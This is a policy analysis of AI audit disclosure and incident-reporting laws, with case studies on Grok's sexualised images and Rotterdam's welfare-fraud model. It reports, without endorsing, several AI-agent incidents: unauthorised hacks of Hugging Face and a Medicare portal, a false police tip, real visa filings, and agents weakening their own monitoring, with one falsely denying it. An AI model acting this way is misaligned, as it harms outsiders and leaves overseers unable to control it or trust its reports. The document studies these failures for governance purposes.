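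These pilots mostly concern how models behave in training and testing, but the same terms would matter just as much to an auditor reviewing a company's customer complaints. At a minimum, the auditor should be able to mark each redaction, give the reason for it and say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

### What a public register would need

The survey of audit tools found no public register where auditors could post their results. Drawing on New York's experience, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. Each audit would be machine-readable and would state the software's version and the period the data cover. Old audits would stay online next to new ones so that an employer couldn't quietly replace a bad result.

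A central website would solve the problem of null compliance only if employers also had to file a short statement whenever they consider any hiring software they use exempt, explaining why. An inspector could then check a random sample of these statements.

The register should also accept records, such as the one about the retail chain, from outside auditors, since companies rarely commission an audit of a problem they haven't noticed. These records could contain false accusations, so the agency could give the company a few weeks to respond, publish its response next to the finding, and label each finding as alleged, reproduced by a second auditor or confirmed by a regulator. Every product would need a permanent number so a hospital or an employer about to buy it could find all its audits, including those other customers had paid for.

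### The case against publishing everything

Raw audit records can expose the people they are meant to protect. If a table shows that a small firm rejected its only two Native Hawaiian applicants, their colleagues may work out who they were. But omitting small groups leaves gaps in the findings. New York lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and in the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. A regulator could hold the full figures and combine several years of data before publishing them.

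Security is a good reason to withhold the exact wording that makes a chatbot leak customers' data, at least until the company has fixed the leak, but it is seldom a reason to hide that the leak exists. Similarly, a supplier of hiring software may fairly keep its code and scoring formula private as trade secrets, partly because applicants could otherwise tailor their CVs to the formula. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold how often the software wrongly rejects people, since competitors could copy little from that figure.

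The fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. A company that expects its own audit to be used as evidence against it may choose an undemanding auditor or not investigate at all. A law could protect companies that publish a problem and fix it promptly, but this might deprive people of compensation for harm they have already suffered. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend making disclosure compulsory only for an audit's "key components", so that other experts can review them.

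The Digital Services Act offers a workable compromise. Under Article 42, a platform may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version of its audit, but it must send the complete report to the regulators and explain each kind of removal. For the retail chain, the public version could contain the rejection rates, the release number and the chain's reply. The regulator would also get the supplier's scoring formula and the real applicants' names, so it could contact them.

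## Incident reports that companies owe to authorities

When an AI system fails, the company that runs it often finds out first, from its logs or its staff, and the law can require it to tell the authorities. American makers of medical devices and self-driving vehicles have had to do this for years. Laws about AI in general are newer. Those in the EU and California already require reports, and those in New York and Illinois will from 1 January 2027. American federal agencies have so far published only voluntary guidance for AI in general.

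| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who gets the report | Who must look into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | The company, under the Code |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authorities | The company |
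| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | The office must review the report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office must review the report |
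| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Both must review the report |
| Federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers and testers of advanced agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | Federal agencies, affected parties and the public | The company |

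### Europe: two duties, one of them postponed

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers much more than accidents, since hiring software that illegally rejects women, for example, can count as a breach of fundamental rights.

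Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the authorities, and the public doesn't see these reports. The provider has up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if somebody died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was widespread. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities.

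The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but in practice it has little to apply to until a system can legally count as high-risk.

The Omnibus did not change Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the model. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It also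 sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Three American states and one definition

The three state laws are nearly identical. They apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Some further duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law firm DWT argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

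The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
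4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading human control.

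Most of the harms in earlier sections fall outside this list. If the pharmacy chatbot's advice doubles a child's dose, nobody has stolen weights or lost control of a model in the ordinary sense. Software that rejects parents for supervisor jobs causes no bodily injury. A companion chatbot that encourages a suicide would probably not count either. A separate California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but that figure measures how often the safeguard was used rather than how often users were harmed.

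The reports can contain little detail. The New York Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires only that the state's reporting form cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The office must review the reports, but the section doesn't require it to question staff, inspect logs or publish a finding about a particular case.

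New York and Illinois exempt these reports from their public-records laws. The public will see at most anonymised totals, which the New York office must send to the governor and legislative leaders every year from 2028. California's first such summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

In New York, a developer with revenue above $500 million that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

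Illinois goes furthest in one respect, by requiring large frontier developers to pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028. In the text that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to check whether the developer complies with the section on safety frameworks. These are documents in which a company explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore notice that a company has no working system for finding incidents, but this check falls short of investigating what went wrong in a given case.

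### The federal idea of a "control incident"

The federal guidance defines an incident differently. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines an SI control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight.

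"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If a hacker hides a command in an email and the agent obeys it, the action counts as instructed, so it isn't treated as the primary cause of a control incident. Control incidents have an AI system as their source. They can overlap with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which have a computer system as their target, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without orders.

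A control incident need not harm anybody or affect anyone outside the company, so the term covers some events that a definition based on harm would leave out. It excludes harm caused by a system that does exactly what its operator wanted, such as a ruined credit rating. The guidance defines a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, even if that incident would have harmed nobody.

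The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the records the guidance recommends, including tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did and a root-cause analysis before the system resumes work. If companies choose to keep such a record, it would be much better than New York's short statement.

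The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, used stronger language in October, saying that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. However, the statement is not a statute with penalties.

States could give the voluntary guidance legal force. New York lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rule, if the state has designated the federal standard as at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this route breaks New York law if it fails to meet that standard. Illinois adds the condition that the federal standard must require independent audits.

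### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards, and its agents, without orders, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident was an obvious candidate for a report to authorities.

California state officials said the breach didn't meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law. The law's author, Scott Wiener, now thinks the state should have adopted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

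The definition explains the officials' answer. It covers an unsupervised cyberattack only if the attack risks more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Two of the other three categories require a death or an injury, and the fourth requires that a model deceived its developer. SB 1047 would have covered some events that harmed nobody, including a model acting on its own, if they demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster. OpenAI could still have argued that this wording didn't apply.

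New York and Illinois set a shorter reporting deadline than California but copied its definition, so if the same breach happened next January, their laws would probably not require a report either.

The outcome in Europe was somewhat better. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The AI Act also exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so another company might claim that it didn't have to report such an event.

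The breach led to a limited, voluntary investigation. GovAI says the investigation produced concrete lessons about building safer systems but left important questions unanswered because its scope was narrow. The breach would almost certainly count as a control incident under the federal guidance, but the guidance didn't exist at the time and wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to do anything.

### A false tip and three dates

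In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. The police complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. Reporting deadlines limit only the time between detection and notification, and how soon a company detects an incident depends on how closely it watches its systems. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the tip had qualified as a critical safety incident, Anthropic could have met the deadline and the police would still have waited two months.

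Such a deadline also gives companies a reason to monitor less, since a company that discovers fewer incidents owes fewer reports. Matias and Zhang describe how developers searched for similar incidents after the Hugging Face breach and quickly found some at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

Another Anthropic case suggests that a model can repeat a mistake for months. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

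A useful incident report form would have separate fields for the date of the event, the date the company detected it and the date it told each affected party. New York and Illinois require only the date of the event. With all three dates, a regulator could see whether a company needs to improve its monitoring or disclose incidents sooner after detecting them.

### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules:

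1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell which agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbour arrangements to encourage candid, early reports.
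7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first and third would have made the most difference in the Hugging Face case. Independent investigation also depends on the fifth, because an outsider who arrives after a company has deleted its logs can do little more than read the company's own account. Attribution matters to the people an agent contacts, because a police officer reading a tip from a stranger has no obvious way to tell that an AI agent wrote it, let alone whose agent it was.

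The second recommendation is a smaller change for the states than it seems. Their forms already record whether an incident involved internal use, so an event inside the company can count if the harm is large enough. However, the definitions set that threshold too high.

Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, criticise the other half of the definition, the threshold based on training compute. They argue that it can't account for agents, and that a system's autonomy, tools and setting are better indicators of risk. For example, a small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

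Open models are another gap, because developers can't observe what goes wrong once people download a model and run it on their own computers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The people running such a worm won't report it, and the models may be too small for the state laws to cover. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy models.

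Their criticism is right about open and small models but less so about agents in general. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and the state laws cover incidents involving its frontier models whether they are used as chatbots or agents. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting requirements because it did too little damage, not because of the compute threshold. Even if a state had replaced the threshold with a better measure of risk, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach as long as the law still required deaths or enormous losses.

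They also point out that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists lack reliable methods to prevent this. An agent's explanation of its own actions is therefore poor evidence, which is another reason to preserve logs.

New York may be the first to go further. A second bill would give regulators more authority over how companies develop models and require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

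### The case for narrower duties

A broad reporting duty could make serious cases hard to find. Suppose a company tests its agents on a million tasks a week, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent tries something outside its permissions before a control stops it. That company alone would have more than 5,000 near misses to report each year. Many of these tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour. An emergency management office that also handles floods and wildfires may have few people who can tell which reports are serious.

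There is also no agreed way to rank incidents. The federal guidance calls for companies to set their own criteria and severity scores and leaves a common scale to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

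Another argument for requiring reports is that policymakers lack evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is a way to collect evidence first, because it lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government means to check their claims.

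This is a good reason for caution about rules on how to build AI, but a weaker reason for caution about narrow reporting requirements. If the purpose of the law is to produce evidence, a threshold that excluded the best-known AI failure of the year defeats that purpose. The Carnegie report itself says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

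To keep the volume of reports manageable, companies could report individually only those events in which an agent, without permission, affected an outsider such as Hugging Face, the State Department or the Philadelphia police. For near misses contained within the company, a quarterly count by type, with full details of the few worst, would probably be enough.

### Candour and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want exactly this information.

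The state laws do little to ease this conflict. In Illinois, the attorney general, who can seek penalties, receives the report directly. In New York, the office must consider passing it to the attorney general. Neither law lets private citizens sue over violations of it, but New York's leaves all other legal remedies intact. The exemption from public-records requests stops a journalist from getting a report from the state, but it doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its copy. A careful lawyer would advise the company to write as little as possible, and the form permits a very short report.

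GovAI's sixth recommendation, a safe harbour, addresses this. A rule modelled on aviation's protection for pilots who report could reduce the penalties for violations that a company reports early and fully, while leaving injured people free to sue. American law on accident investigation suggests another approach. In a suit for damages, courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but lawyers can use the facts its investigators gathered. This lets investigators speak plainly about causes without hiding the facts from victims.

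If the safe harbour is too generous, a company could report every known defect on the day of release and then claim immunity for the injuries that followed. Protection should depend on the company fixing the fault, which is why GovAI's seventh recommendation belongs with the sixth.

Employees offer some check on a company that prefers not to report. Illinois requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it and send quarterly summaries to directors. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to DWT.

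### What companies disclose by choice

Most of what the public knows about these failures has come from outside the compulsory reporting systems. GovAI attributes the recent discoveries to disclosures by AI companies, independent research, government evaluators, and companies that rogue agents had breached.

OpenAI has published the most systematic series of incident disclosures. By 16 October 2026, it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one June incident, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

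Four days later OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

This comes close to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. But the law also requires that the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A company that sincerely believes an incident was benign needn't report it, so the regulator may have no chance to dispute that judgment.

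Voluntary disclosure has been more informative than anything the state laws have yet made public, and companies that publish such cases deserve some credit. But as with the incident databases, the number of cases doesn't indicate which company is safest, and a company can stop publishing at any time.

### What investors learn

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must also tell investors, in regular reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about every "material" risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. False statements can lead to lawsuits. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

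Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these warnings match the harm that AI has actually done. They merged the three general incident databases into 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model sorted both the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents there were filings from before and after the event, which allowed a comparison:

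| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Whether filings covered a risk depended heavily on who bore the harm. They covered the type of risk involved in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases involving damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of risk but not the second.

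Matching by type of risk is a lenient test. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which an investor would learn little about any product. The filings did much worse on stricter measures. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only about 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning with details of what had happened. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Chincholikar and Chawla looked for AI incidents in later filings and also found that companies rarely mention specific ones.

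The coding seems sound. The model's labels closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents (a kappa of 0.92), and two people who checked 94 of the matches accepted 89. The main finding also holds with broader categories. With seven instead of 24, 42% of incidents still had no matching disclosure, and 26% had none even when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. However, the incidents come from public databases, which have the same gaps as news coverage. The filings also leave out companies with no publicly traded shares. Anthropic, for example, filed for a stock-market listing only in October 2026.

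A missing warning doesn't mean a company broke the law. The Turkish news sites lost readers and revenue, but Alphabet's shareholders may have lost nothing. The EU's sustainability rules apply "double materiality", meaning companies also report their effects on other people. However, none of the ten topics in the EU's reporting standards deals specifically with AI.

More of the current kind of disclosure might not help much. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of attacks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the warnings became a worse predictor of later breaches. Disclosing specific facts has a better record. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings. An equivalent for AI would be a yearly count of the incidents a company knows about, with the dates when it detected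 each one and told the people affected.

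## Taking findings to regulators, courts and the press

Companies' reporting duties cover few of the harms that outsiders find, so outsiders usually have to report their findings themselves. Suppose the nonprofit that tested the retail chain's hiring software has finished its record and the chain still hasn't replied. The nonprofit can complain to a regulator, help a rejected applicant sue, or give the record to a journalist. The main difference between these routes is whether anyone is required to respond.

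| Route | Who may use it | What it needs | Must anybody answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act complaint, Article 85 | Any person or organisation, harmed or not | Grounds to think somebody has broken the Act | The authority must take the complaint into account but owes no decision |
| Digital Services Act complaint, Article 53 | Users of the service in the EU, or a body acting for them | A duty the service has breached, with examples | A national regulator must assess it and tell the parties its status |
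| Data-protection complaint, GDPR Article 77 | People whose data an organisation uses, or a nonprofit acting for them | Signs that the organisation misused their data | Yes, with news of progress or a result within three months |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | Signs of an unfair or deceptive business practice | No |
| US state attorney general | Anyone, usually a resident | A breach of state law, often on consumer protection | No, though many offices forward complaints to the company |
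| Lawsuit | Usually a person the system harmed; in some countries an association | Proof of the harm, its cause and the breach of law | Yes, the defendant must respond, and the court must rule unless the parties settle |
| Journalists | Anyone | Material a reporter can check | No |

Since August 2026, Article 85 of the EU AI Act has let almost anyone file a complaint, but the complaint must allege a breach of a rule already in force. The rules for hiring software start only in December 2027, so a complaint about the retail chain would have little legal basis before then. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect at the start of December 2026, so a complaint about such a tool could succeed now. The EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and the formal right to complain to it belongs to companies that build products on those models.

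People file Digital Services Act complaints with the Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator in their own country. A European Commission release reprinted by IT-Online mentions this right for people harmed by AI-generated images. The coordinator may pass the complaint to the country where the platform is based, often Ireland. The Commission decides for itself whether to open a case about a very large platform. A complaint may therefore be added to a file without ever getting its own decision.

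The right to complain is also limited to users of the service. If a woman has never used X but somebody altered her photograph on it, she would do better with a data-protection complaint, because the photograph is her personal data. If the data-protection authority ignores her for three months, she can take it to court. She can also ask the company for a copy of the data it holds about her, which may include evidence she lacks.

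Data-protection authorities can act quickly when they choose to. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, the Italian authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, according to Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*

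The Federal Trade Commission adds complaints from the public to a database that other law enforcers can search, but doesn't resolve individual cases. A nonprofit will probably get further with a letter that names the legal breach and includes the evidence. For the pharmacy chatbot, the best argument may be that the chain acted deceptively, since it promised that the chatbot followed the dosing label. A state attorney general can bring a similar case under state law and may take more interest in a local company.

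A lawsuit is the only route that lets an individual force a company to hand over internal records. It also costs the most, often takes years and can end in a confidential settlement. The retail chain's test applicants were invented and lost nothing, so a real applicant would normally have to sue. Small claims can be simpler. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot made up a refund policy.

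Journalists need people willing to speak, documents they can check and a story their readers will follow. A statistical pattern is often harder to get published than one shocking case, even when the pattern is better evidence. Reporters normally ask the company for comment before they publish, and companies sometimes answer that request after ignoring months of letters.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

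Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which has the same owner as X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children, and it posted the results publicly as replies. A plain request to put someone in a bikini was enough.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit funded by foundations, measured this within days. On 2 January the group collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for any kind of content (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). The group used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions as the model. Of the 20,000 images, 53% showed somebody in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people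 appeared to be women.

About 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but this includes harmless pictures. Bouchaud reviewed that 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that X had earlier sued, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and counted 101 sexualised images of children. Scaled up to all the images Grok made in that period, that gives roughly 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them of children. Because the second estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put it anywhere between about 19,000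 and 28,000, not counting any mistakes about a person's age.

The New York Times published a third estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026): Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women. To make the estimate, the newspaper ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reporters checked a selection.

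The shares of 41%, 53% and 65% cover different dates and definitions, so they don't contradict one another. AI Forensics counted clothing, CCDH counted sexualised images of anybody, and the newspaper counted only women. The figures for children are further apart, with CCDH's rate more than three times AI Forensics'. The same differences may explain this gap, but the gap is still a good reason to treat 23,000 as a rough figure.

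Later publications sometimes repeated these numbers inaccurately. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure was a central estimate, and whether each image was illegal is a separate question. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes the 50,000 posts as requests for images, but the first report had found only that at least a quarter of them were.

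#### Who can take credit

The dates make it possible to rule out some claims about what caused what.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation after two members of parliament raise the matter |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its first figures |
| 8 January | The European Commission extends an order that X keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
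| 12 January | The British regulator Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 22 January | CCDH and the New York Times publish their estimates |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal case |

The French investigation began three days before AI Forensics published its report, so the report can't have prompted it. CCDH's estimate came after X had announced its restrictions and the French, British and Californian investigations had begun, so it can't have caused any of them. It appeared four days before the Commission opened its formal case, but the Commission had asked X about Grok as early as September 2025. A news account republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission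 launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes X's change of course to pressure from European regulators. AI Forensics' report probably added to that pressure, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the victims, lawmakers and reporters who were complaining in the same week.

The group's most useful contribution may have been repeating its measurement. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of images showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half two weeks earlier. This suggests that some safeguards had begun to work before X announced them. But paying users made only 22% of the images before 9 January and nearly all of them afterwards, so part of the drop may reflect a change in who was using the tool.

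AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations on Grok's own website and app, where the problem was worse. Most involved nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics sent images suspected of showing children to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise under the Digital Services Act. It did not publish any of the images. CCDH rechecked its own sample on 15 January and found that 29% of the sexualised images of children were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

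Other groups could copy nearly all of this. They would need to sample without filtering for the worst content, save the material before anyone deletes it and repeat the same measurement after the company claims to have fixed the problem. They should also arrange in advance for an authorised body to receive anything illegal. Drawing a random sample from a known total, as CCDH did, would also let them turn a percentage into an estimate of how many images exist.

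#### What the investigations have produced

Reuters found in early February that Grok was still making sexualised images of people without their consent, despite X's restrictions (OECD, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*, 2026). Britain's data-protection regulator opened its own case at about the same time (OECD, *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation*, 2026).

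Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block access to the site. After nine months it had done neither. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside those on protecting children from harmful content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision, and it hadn't yet issued that notice.

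The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December. One issue is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok to the platform, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If a platform can leave a product out of its own assessment, the yearly audit of that assessment may miss the product too.

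Such cases take years. The Commission opened one against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings in December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in September 2028. The Commission's earlier case on X's treatment of researchers was faster, reaching a fine in two years.

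A group that measures a problem in January therefore has to keep studying it for a long time. Groups like AI Forensics have few legal powers, rely largely on grants and need access that the company they study can remove. AlgorithmWatch, a similar organisation in Berlin, was also studying sexualised images on X, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the research. Since these groups choose their own targets, a less famous product could do similar harm without anybody measuring it.

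### A welfare-fraud score in Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them for fraud every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model to help decide whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city later took over development.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom based in the Netherlands, spent about two years sending more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to European authorities about software of this kind. Many authorities refused to release any technical information. Rotterdam was unusually open, and the reporters obtained the code, the finished model and its training data, which covered 12,707 people the city had investigated. In March 2023 they published the results with the magazine WIRED as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

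The model combined 500 decision trees, each of which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, and used 315 facts about a person. These included age, sex and command of Dutch, but also a caseworker's opinion of the person and the length of their last romantic relationship. The reporters tested the model in three steps:

1. They ran people's data through the model to get a risk score for each person.
2. They changed one fact, such as a person's sex, and left everything else the same.
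3. They compared the two scores and the person's place in the ranking.

Being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch tended to raise the score. The reporters had the model, so they could show this directly instead of inferring it from complaints.

Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021, two years before the investigation was published, so the reporting did not cause the suspension. The city acted after an external review found that residents could not know whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The reporters showed in detail how the bias worked and gave other cities a reason to examine their own systems. They could not show how many people the city had wrongly investigated, because their data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate.

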